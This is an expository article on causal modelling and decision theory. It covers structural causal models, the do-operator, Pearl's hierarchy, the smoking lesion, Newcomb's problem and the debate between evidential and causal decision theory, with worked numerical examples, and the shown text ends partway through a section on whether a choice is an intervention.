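# Causal modelling in agent foundations: causal decision theory and embedded agency

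## Causal models, interventions and decision problems

Agent foundations is the formal study of what it means to hold beliefs, weigh options and choose among them. Much of its vocabulary comes from causal modelling, the mathematics of what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. Philosophers use causal models to state causal decision theory, in which a rational agent ranks its acts by their effects. Researchers on embedded agency use the same models to try to describe an agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about, but they run into the models' limits.

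The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces causal models to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The modern versions owe most to work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and joint work by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

### Acts, states and expected utility

A decision problem starts with a list of acts open to an agent and a list of states, which are ways the world might be. The states exclude one another and leave nothing out, so exactly one of them obtains. An act and a state together fix an outcome. The agent supplies two sets of numbers: credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability, and utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

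EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

The standard rule is to choose an act whose expected utility no other act exceeds. Most of the difficulty sits in the word "if".

Consider a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So she may as well go out. The lecture chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on her case:

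| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

She is right that going out is better in each column, by 4 units if she passes and by 6 if she fails. If she used the same credence in passing for both rows, going out would always win. But she should use a different credence for each row, because she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of going out is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

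So the weight on each state has to vary with the act. The easiest way to do this is to read P(state if act) as the conditional probability P(state | act), the probability of the state and act together divided by the probability of the act. This leads to good advice for the student, but conditional probability does not generally measure influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If a toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, because it suggests that the coin is biased towards heads, but it has no effect on the next toss.

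Two propositions can therefore be independent in more than one sense. They are probabilistically independent if learning one does not change the agent's credence in the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. The student's act and her result are independent in neither sense, so we cannot tell from her case which kind of independence matters for choice. To tell, we need an example in which an act is evidence for a state but does not influence it.

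### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking was not to blame, because some genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. This was false, but it is still used as a thought experiment, usually with a "lesion" in place of the gene.

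Suppose, then, that a fifth of the population has a lesion. Of the people with the lesion 80% smoke, and of the people without it 20% do. Half of those with the lesion develop cancer, against 5% of those without. Smoking has no effect on cancer at all. A thousand typical people divide up like this:

| | People | Of whom develop cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 160 | 80 |
| Lesion, doesn't smoke | 40 | 20 |
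| No lesion, smokes | 160 | 8 |
| No lesion, doesn't smoke | 640 | 32 |

These are bare frequencies, with nothing in them about what causes what. A structural causal model supplies the missing part. It consists of one equation per variable, and each equation yields the variable's value from its direct causes (its "parents") together with a random term, U, which stands for every other influence on it:

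X := f(parents of X, U)

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the programmer's assignment sign := in place of an equals sign because the equations run one way only, from causes on the right to an effect on the left. For the lesion, let u, v and w be three random numbers between 0 and 1, each independent of the others. Then one model that fits the story is:

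- lesion := yes if u is below 0.2, otherwise no
- smoke := yes if v is below 0.8 (for someone with the lesion) or below 0.2 (for someone without), otherwise no
- cancer := yes if w is below 0.5 (with the lesion) or below 0.05 (without), otherwise no

Smoking does not appear in the third equation, so it is harmless in this model. Sjölander's own version includes it to cover cases in which smoking harms some people.

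Every such model has a causal graph, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the graph is

smoke ← lesion → cancer

A standard causal graph has no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly or in what way.

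If the random terms are independent, the graph also fixes the form of the probabilities. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's parents:

P(lesion, smoke, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoke | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

For a smoker with the lesion who develops cancer, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, which is the 80 people per thousand in the first row of the table. A graph and a set of such factors are useful for many purposes even without underlying equations. Together they form a causal Bayesian network, provided that the arrows represent direct causal influence.

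### Learning that someone smokes, and making someone smoke

A doctor learns that a patient smokes, and learns nothing else about him. Half of the 320 smokers in the table have the lesion, so her credence that he has it goes up from 0.2 to 0.5. Her credence that he will develop cancer follows:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

Only 40 of the 680 non-smokers have the lesion, a proportion of about 0.059. For a patient who doesn't smoke, then:

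P(cancer | not smoke) = 0.059 × 0.5 + 0.941 × 0.05 ≈ 0.076

The doctor is conditioning on the habit, reasoning backwards from it to its cause and then forwards from the cause to the disease. This inference accounts for the whole gap between 0.275 and 0.076. Statisticians call the pattern confounding.

Now suppose instead that someone makes the patient smoke, whatever his own inclinations. This is an intervention, and the notation for it, which is Pearl's, is do(smoke). In the model it means striking out the second equation, writing "smoke := yes" in its place, and leaving the first and third exactly as they were. In the graph it means cutting the arrow from lesion to smoke:

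smoke    lesion → cancer

The patient's smoking now has a cause outside the model, and so it is no longer evidence about his lesion. The probability of the lesion stays at 0.2, and

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The sum for do(not smoke) is the same because smoking does not appear in it, so the probability of cancer is again 0.14. Of the thousand people, 140 would develop cancer whether everyone was made to smoke or everyone was forbidden to.

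Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives a general formula for graphs in which a third variable affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the terms of the lesion, it sets these two lines apart:

P(cancer | smoke) = sum over lesion status of P(cancer | smoke, lesion status) × P(lesion status | smoke)

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = sum over lesion status of P(cancer | smoke, lesion status) × P(lesion status)

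The two lines differ only in their weights. The first weights the two groups by their shares among smokers, and the second by their shares in the whole population. Every term on the right of the second line is an ordinary probability, which one could estimate from records without making anyone smoke. But one needs the graph to know that this formula is the right one.

An intervention deletes one factor from the factorised distribution. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines do() for causal Bayesian networks this way. Intervening to make a person smoke removes P(smoke | lesion) from the product, keeps the other factors, and gives probability zero to any combination in which the person doesn't smoke. A randomised trial does the same thing physically. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug, the patient's education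 and health insurance no longer affect who takes it, so any remaining correlation between the drug and recovery is caused by the drug.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models has an example whose graph has the same shape but which doesn't require readers to think of smoking as harmless. In it, a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. With the entry's numbers, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and 0.12 given that she doesn't, but it is 0.26 whether an intervention makes her eat one or prevents her from eating one.

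### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, named the scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Three questions about not smoking, which sound much alike in English, fall on different levels and have very different answers:

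| Level | Activity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is cancer in someone who turns out not to smoke? | 0.076 |
| Intervention | Doing | How likely is cancer in someone whom others prevent from smoking? | 0.14 |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | A woman smokes and has cancer. How likely is it that she would have had cancer if she had not smoked? | 1 |

Pearl claims that answering a question on one level of the hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. The lesion example shows this for the step from the first level to the second. The numbers in the thousand-person table could all stay the same if, instead, smoking caused the lesion and the lesion caused cancer.

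smoke → lesion → cancer

This graph fits the table as well as the other did. In both, smoking and cancer correlate overall, and the correlation disappears among people with the same lesion status. But now no arrow runs into smoking, so intervening on smoking removes no arrows, and P(cancer | do(smoke)) equals P(cancer | smoke), which is 0.275. The two graphs therefore give different answers about what would happen if everyone smoked. More data of the same kind would not show which graph is right, but a trial would, and so would knowing whether the smoking or the lesion came first.

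### A counterfactual in three steps

We have not yet derived the third answer in the table above. A counterfactual concerns a particular case, so the calculation has to keep the information about what actually happened while changing one thing. Pearl's procedure has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction (*Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*).

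Abduction means inferring the random terms from the evidence. The woman smokes and has cancer. Of the 88 people per thousand of whom both are true, 80 have the lesion, so the probability that she has it is 10/11, or about 0.91. If she does, her w was somewhere below 0.5. If she doesn't, it was below 0.05. (The random terms started out independent and are so no longer: anyone who now learned her u would learn something about her w.)

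Action is the same surgery as before. Strike out her smoking equation and write "smoke := no".

The prediction step runs the altered equations on the random terms from the first step. Her u is unchanged, so she has the lesion if she had it before. Her w is also unchanged, and smoking does not appear in the cancer equation, so she has cancer in every case and the probability is 1.

The order of the steps matters. To predict the result of an intervention, one first changes the model to represent the intervention, then updates on anything observed afterwards. To evaluate a counterfactual, one updates on the evidence before changing the model, because the evidence comes from a world in which nobody intervened.

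The same abduction step also helps answer the harder question of whether she would have had cancer without the lesion. We now set "lesion := no", so she has cancer only if w is below 0.05. If she actually has the lesion (probability 10/11), her w is equally likely to be anywhere below 0.5, so the chance that it is below 0.05 is 1/10. If she doesn't have the lesion (probability 1/11), her w is already below 0.05. The probability that she would have had cancer without the lesion is therefore 10/11 × 1/10 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18.

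That figure depends on a detail of the cancer equation that the frequencies do not determine. The equation uses the same random term w for a person with or without the lesion, so anyone who would get cancer without the lesion would also get it with the lesion. A different model could give each person two independent random terms, one used if the person has the lesion and the other if not. This model gives the same frequencies in the thousand-person table and the same result for every intervention on smoking or on the lesion, but the answer to the counterfactual drops to 10/11 × 0.05 + 1/11, about 0.14. Depending on how the two terms are correlated, the answer can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.18.

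This problem arises in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models describes a man who sues his employer after being exposed to asbestos and diagnosed with lung cancer. In his population, the cancer rate is 11% among people exposed to asbestos and 6% among the rest. These rates alone narrow the probability that he would have stayed healthy without the asbestos only to between 0.45 and 1. The standard in American civil law is "more probable than not", or above 0.5, so the rates don't settle whether he meets it.

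### What a model takes for granted

None of these calculations is better than the model it starts from, and the model makes several commitments that the arithmetic never checks.

A modeller can draw wrong causal conclusions by choosing the variables badly. The variables have to be distinct. If one is X + Y and another is Y + Z, the two will correlate merely because both include Y. They also have to be fine-grained enough. Suppose the lesion comes in degrees, and a severe one makes both smoking and cancer more likely than a mild one does. If the model records only whether a lesion is present, then among people who have one, smokers will more often have a severe lesion and so will get cancer more often. A modeller who overlooked the degrees would wrongly attribute the extra cancer to smoking.

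Treating the random terms as independent assumes that no cause outside the model affects two variables inside it. If stress leads people to smoke and also causes cancer, then v and w are not independent and 0.14 is the wrong answer. Sjölander's remedy is to add such common causes to the model as variables with their own equations, which works only for the causes the modeller has thought of. Pearl holds that large-scale systems are deterministic and that the random terms stand for unmeasured causes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the factorisation need not hold for systems with real chance, while Hausman and Woodward have defended it for those systems too.

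Data can sometimes expose a mistake of this kind. In the lesion graph, no arrow joins smoking and cancer, so smokers and non-smokers with the same lesion status should have the same cancer rate. If they don't, the graph is wrong or incomplete. Sjölander adds an arrow from smoking to cancer, so every pair of variables is joined by an arrow and this test is no longer available. Pearl says that no data could refute or corroborate a graph like this, and that the estimate rests on the assumptions alone.

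The remaining commitment is that intervening on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged. Removing the equation for smoking must leave the equation for cancer intact, and whether it does depends on how people are made to smoke. Ordering them to smoke and supplying ordinary cigarettes may meet this condition. A drug that induces a craving and also scars the lungs will not, because it changes the cancer equation too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require a causal model to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. In most examples both are too obvious to mention, but they are less obvious when the variable is an agent's own choice. Philosophers dispute whether a choice is an intervention at all.

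### Why a theory of agents needs interventions

An agent making a decision wants to know what would happen under each possible action, including actions it has never taken. It cannot learn this from records of past behaviour alone. Pearl gives the example of a firm considering doubling its price. The firm's sales data come from prices it chose in the past, for whatever reasons it had then, and customers may react quite differently if it raises the price now.

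The two graphs for the thousand-person table have different implications for a smoker who wants to avoid cancer and is thinking of quitting. If the lesion causes smoking, quitting will not lower her risk. If smoking causes the lesion, her risk would have been 0.076 instead of 0.275 had she never started, and quitting may still help a beginner whose lesion has not yet formed. Her conditional probabilities are the same in both cases, so a theory of choice that used only conditional probabilities could not describe the difference between the two cases or explain why quitting makes sense in one and looks pointless in the other.

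Some decision theorists accept that consequence. MacDermott and colleagues place evidential decision theory at the first of Pearl's levels, whereas causal decision theory needs a model at the second. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence, so it recommends that she not smoke on either graph. Causal decision theory recommends against smoking only on the second graph. But an evidential theorist who is content with the first level still needs the do-operator to state the causal theorist's objection.

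## Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both recommend the act with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. EDT uses the probability of each state conditional on the act:

V(act) = sum over all states of P(state | act) × utility(act and state)

CDT uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act:

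U(act) = sum over all states of P(state would obtain if she performed the act) × utility(act and state)

The letters V and U come from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). V measures how much an agent would welcome the news that she is going to perform an act, and U measures how well the act serves her goals.

In the earlier smoking lesion example, we can assign a utility of +10 to smoking and −100 to cancer for the person choosing. The probability of cancer is 0.275 given that she smokes and 0.076 given that she doesn't, but it would be 0.14 under an intervention that set her choice either way.

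| | V (EDT) | U (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 27.5 = −17.5 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Abstain | −7.6 | −14 |

So EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. The two values of U differ by exactly 10, the value of smoking, and would still differ by 10 if cancer were far more likely. Most people agree with CDT here, because abstaining would spare her some bad news but would not reduce her risk of cancer.

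### Newcomb's problem

Opinion divides much more evenly over a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. If it guessed that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it guessed that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. She knows all this, including that the predictor is usually right.

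| | Million in opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be dollars, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time about people of either kind. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and EDT recommends one box by a huge margin. CDT doesn't need the predictor's accuracy at all. Write q for the agent's credence that the million is there. Neither act would change what is in the box, so q goes into both rows:

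U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Both boxes come out better by $1,000 at every value of q.

A 99% predictor is science fiction, but EDT recommends one box with a far worse one. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gives the condition: P(million | one box) must exceed P(million | both boxes) by more than 0.001, which is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way people choose, this means p − (1 − p) > 0.001, or p > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is barely distinguishable from a coin. (The lopsided prizes account for this. With $2,000 in the opaque box instead of a million, the threshold would be 75%.)

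The problem doesn't need a predictor either, only an inferior act that correlates with a good state without promoting it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner's choice serving as the prediction of the other's. Suppose one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. V is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence, so EDT recommends silence. But confessing would save her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner doesn't, so CDT recommends confessing.

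### The dominance argument

An act dominates another when it does better in every state. The argument from dominance for taking both boxes has four premises:

1. The opaque box already holds a million or nothing, and the agent's choice has no influence on which.
2. If it holds the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
4. If one act does better than another in every state, and neither act influences which state obtains, then the first act is the rational one.

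The first three are stipulated in the problem, so an evidentialist has to reject the fourth. The example of the student who reasoned her way out of studying shows that dominance requires the states to be independent of the acts in some sense, since studying affected whether she passed. A causal decision theorist thinks causal independence is enough, while an evidentialist thinks the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in Newcomb's problem.

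*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents an argument, going back to Nozick, for accepting the causal version. Imagine that the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for her. Whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million, the friend will signal "both". The agent therefore knows what a trustworthy and fully informed adviser would tell her, so she may as well follow that advice without waiting for the signal, or even without having the friend.

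The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that EDT also has an odd consequence here. Suppose the predictor offers to show the agent the contents before she chooses. Once she has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever she saw. Looking is therefore as bad news as taking both boxes, and an agent who follows EDT would pay $500 not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. When both boxes are transparent from the start, the case becomes a test for theories that evaluate policies instead of acts.

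An evidentialist can admit all of this and point out that people who take the friend's advice nearly always leave with a thousand dollars.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

That remark is the core of the best-known argument for one box:

1. People who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.
2. Everyone can see this before choosing.
3. The agent wants only money.
4. If a way of choosing foreseeably leaves people with less of what they want than another way would, it is not the rational way to choose.

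Here the causal decision theorist is the one who rejects the fourth premise. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". One-boxers found a full box, and each of them could have had $1,000 more by taking both. The two sides can agree on what would have happened but disagree about whether it matters. In *Riches and Rationality*, for example, the one-boxer Erica agrees with the two-boxer Chloe that Erica would be $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes, but Erica still thinks that she chose well.

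A comparison of averages can't be enough by itself, as an analogy shows. Suppose there are two buttons, "blonde" and "dark", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person has no reason to press it. This defeats a crude form of the argument, but a one-boxer can reply that dark-haired people know their hair colour, and given that knowledge EDT also recommends that they press "dark". In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent knows in advance tells her which group she belongs to. The causal decision theorist has to say that she should treat the contents of the box as fixed even though she doesn't know them, which is the fourth premise of the dominance argument again.

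Lewis thought that the argument ends in a standoff. Two-boxers say that a good enough predictor can reward any kind of irrationality, so the wealth of one-boxers proves nothing. Lewis replied that a one-boxer can reject this on her own view of what is irrational. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns taking one box, then one-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends one box. If EDT condemns taking both, then two-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends both. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, he never leaves the million, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Each supposition contradicts itself, so no such predictor is possible. By a one-boxer's standards, then, nobody can foreseeably reward irrationality on that scale, and she can consistently treat wealth as a sign of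 rationality, while a two-boxer can go on denying that it is one. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also defends the view that the argument does not settle the dispute.

Some causal decision theorists concede that an agent who expects to meet the predictor later has good reason, on CDT, to make herself into a person who takes one box, because that would influence the prediction. But they maintain that when the boxes are in front of her, taking both is still the rational act, however poorly she prepared. Whether the rational disposition can be separated from the rational act in this way is a harder question than the concession suggests, and several later decision theories start from the view that it cannot.

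### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that evidential decision theory already allows taking both boxes. His argument is easiest to follow in the lesion example. The lesion presumably makes someone smoke by giving her a craving, which she would notice. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" that the lesion is supposed to produce.

Suppose the lesion causes a craving in 80% of those who have it, and 20% of other people have the craving too. Whether someone with the craving gives in to it depends on things unrelated to the lesion. A person who feels the craving should have credence 0.5 that she has the lesion and 0.275 that she will develop cancer, whether or not she smokes. V is now −17.5 for smoking and −27.5 for abstaining. For someone who feels no craving but would still enjoy a cigarette, V is 2.4 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining.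 In both cases EDT recommends smoking, by the same margin of 10 as CDT, because knowing whether one has the craving "screens off" the evidence that the act would otherwise provide.

In Newcomb's problem, Eells takes the agent's beliefs and desires to be the common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The million is then equally likely given either act, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

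The defence depends on how well the agent knows herself. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and that a theory of rational choice should cover those agents too. Paul Horwich raised the subtler objection that an agent may know her beliefs and desires perfectly but be unsure how they produce her choices. She may doubt, for instance, that she maximises expected utility. Her choice is then still evidence about what kind of chooser she is, and so about the prediction. Lewis's reply to a different objection suggests that this kind of uncertainty is normal for anyone who is still deliberating, because she is not yet sure what she will do and so must be uncertain about her credences, her utilities or the standards of rationality she will follow.

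Eells answered Horwich with a version of the defence in which the agent keeps updating as she deliberates. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that this version still doesn't bring EDT into line with CDT in every case, and that where it does, EDT gives the right advice for the wrong reason. Huttegger (2023, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) developed the reconciliation further and noted that it can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. That limits the defence a good deal, because Newcomb's problem can be set up so that the predictor has information about the agent that she lacks. The defence is still plausible for medical cases, in which the cause works through something the patient can feel.

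### Conditionals, factors, hypotheses and images

Causal decision theorists analyse "the probability that the state would obtain if she performed the act" in different ways. Armendt counts four early versions of the theory, which he finds similar in spirit but different in philosophically important ways.

Robert Stalnaker suggested the earliest in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it. To reconcile expected utility with dominance, Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional, P(A > S), where "A > S" means "if I did A, S would obtain". In Gibbard and Harper's description, a person weighing a major decision asks of each act what would happen if he performed it. The conditional "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen one box" is true just when the predictor did foresee one box, so its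 probability is q. The conditional "if I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen one box" has probability q for the same reason.

This works only if the conditionals are not given a "backtracking" reading, on which one reasons from a later event to an earlier one. On such a reading, *If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten* can be true of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. Similarly, an agent who took both boxes can truly say that if she had taken one, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the argument for two boxes fails. *Two-boxing is irrational*, the source of the bedtime example, doubts that ordinary English excludes backtracking readings, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need.

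Chance also causes problems for calculating expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. If so, "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both false and both have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet an expected utility of zero and permits it, even though it is certain to lose money.

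Skyrms avoided conditionals altogether. He divided the world into factors outside the agent's influence, K, and factors she may influence, C:

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over C of P(C | K and A) × utility(C, K and A)]

In the lesion case, K is whether she has the lesion and C is whether she develops cancer. Smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 50 = −40 if she has the lesion and 10 − 5 = 5 if she doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4, the same answer as before. The formula again uses conditional probabilities, but only among people with the same lesion status, so the lesion can no longer confound them.

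Lewis's version has the same outer structure. His K's are dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies in full how everything that matters to the agent depends, or fails to depend, causally on what she does now:

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × V(A and K)

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On one, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. A dependency hypothesis may also specify chances instead of outcomes, so it can cover the coin bet even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. "If I took the bet, I would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100" can still be true, and it gives the bet an expected utility of −99.5.

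Even the chances may be indeterminate, however. If you had one more child than you ever actually have, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? James Joyce, whose example this is, thinks there is no answer. He and Sobel therefore use a more general operation, imaging, which Lewis had introduced for other purposes. Divide the agent's credence among possible worlds. To image on an act, take each world in which she does not perform it and move that world's probability to the nearest worlds in which she does, with causal relations determining which worlds count as near. Conditioning, by contrast, discards the worlds in which she does not perform the act and scales up the rest. Here are both operations for an agent who faces the 99% predictor and is equally likely to choose either way:

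| World | Credence | Conditioned on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

The large credence in "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", because the nearest world in which she takes one box has the same contents. An interventionist formulation would replace the imaged probability with P(S | do(A)), which gives the same numbers for this problem.

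### Dividing up the states

There is more than one way to list the states in a decision problem. Newcomb's problem could equally well have this table:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With the states "right" and "wrong", neither act dominates. Suppose someone reasons that the predictor's general reliability has nothing to do with her choice, and so uses unconditional probabilities of 0.99 for "right" and 0.01 for "wrong". One box then gets 990,000 and both boxes get 11,000. With the original states, the same formula, P(state) × utility, put both boxes ahead by $1,000. The formula is therefore not partition invariant, because its result depends on how one divides up the states.

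Lewis's remedy was to allow only dependency hypotheses as states. "The prediction is right" doesn't qualify, because whether it is right depends on what the agent does. Stalnaker's formula handles the new table without that restriction. If she took one box, the prediction would be right just in case the predictor foresaw one box, which has probability q. If she took both, it would be right just in case the predictor foresaw both, which has probability 1 − q. So

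U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

as before. Sobel and Joyce went further and constructed causal formulas that are invariant under their assumptions. In these, the utility attached to an act and a state has to reflect what the act would lead to given that state.

EDT has this property without any repair. On either table, V is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and it stays the same under every partition. Much of EDT's appeal is that it has this property and avoids causal notions, which many philosophers have found obscure.

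### When the formulations agree

In Newcomb's problem, all the classical versions of CDT recommend taking both boxes. Gallow proves more generally that Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas give the same numbers if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and if each outcome combines an act with a state and settles everything the agent cares about. Gallow also proves that Lewis's and Joyce's formulas agree if there is always a fact about what the chances would be, if imaging reproduces those chances, and if the agent has no evidence about the future that goes beyond the chances, such as evidence from a reliable crystal ball. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree under similar conditions.

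Outside those conditions, the choice between them can matter. *The faulty signal problem* (Listwa 2018) uses a case to argue for Sobel's imaging over Lewis's formula. Lewis still conditions on the act within each dependency hypothesis, which Listwa thinks keeps part of EDT's picture of the agent as a producer of evidence.

The difference between U and V can disappear once the agent updates on her own choice. Suppose she takes one box and updates on having done so. "If I took one box, there would be a million" is now true just when there is a million, and her credence in that is 0.99, the old conditional probability. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco derives a general collapse of this kind from assumptions that both camps accept. She sees it as a problem for the whole debate when philosophers conduct it in terms of counterfactuals.

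### Is the theory really about causes?

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that causal decision theory has the wrong name. Suppose you want a window broken and don't care how, and someone else's rock is already on its way to it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it would be wasted effort because the window would break anyway. Hedden concluded that what matters is whether the outcome would be good if you performed the act, rather than whether the act would cause something good. He proposed calling the theory "counterfactual decision theory".

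Gallow replies that the founders were already counterfactual decision theorists, apart from Skyrms, and that even Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. The word "causal" is still apt because there are two causal relations here. Your throw would be a cause of the breaking, which is why you would be liable for the window, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. CDT evaluates acts by their influence, so it recommends keeping the rock.

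Another of Hedden's cases concerns acts that people value for their own sake. You would like a walk before dinner and cake at dinner, and the walk won't affect whether you get cake. Hedden thinks that CDT, taken literally, ignores the walk's value because a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow answers that the theory assigns utilities to combinations of acts and states, so the walk's value counts. If the walk and the cake each have utility 2 and there is an even chance of cake, U is 3 for walking and 1 for staying at home.

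In the last case, Q is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 otherwise. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, so you expect to win $1 if you take A and to lose $1 if you take B. Hedden argues that CDT must nevertheless forbid A, because you cannot influence the initial state or the laws, and B pays $9 more whether Q is true or false.

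Gallow objects that nobody can take B while Q is true, so Q cannot be one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which must be compatible with every available act. CDT's recommendation then depends on what would have been different had you chosen otherwise. If the microscopic details of the distant past would have been different, CDT recommends A. If there would instead have been a small violation of the actual laws, its recommendation depends on how confident you already are that you will take A, and changes at a probability of 9/11. Gallow argues that Hedden's counterfactual theory gives the same recommendations as Lewis's on either assumption.

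## Whether a choice is an intervention

In 1994 the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that evidential and causal decision theorists share one standard of rational choice, despite their different formulas V and U, and disagree about a matter of fact. On their view, everyone should maximise expected utility conditional on the act. The evidential theorist takes the act to be an ordinary event with ordinary causes, while the causal theorist takes it to be an intervention and so conditions on a different event. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes their explanation that the two camps' recommendations differ "because they differ about whether an action is an intervention".

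Newcomb's problem shows how this works. The choice and the prediction are correlated although neither influences the other, so they need a common cause, such as the agent's disposition. Now add a variable I for an intervention, which is a further cause of the choice with no causes of its own in the graph:

prediction ← disposition → choice ← I

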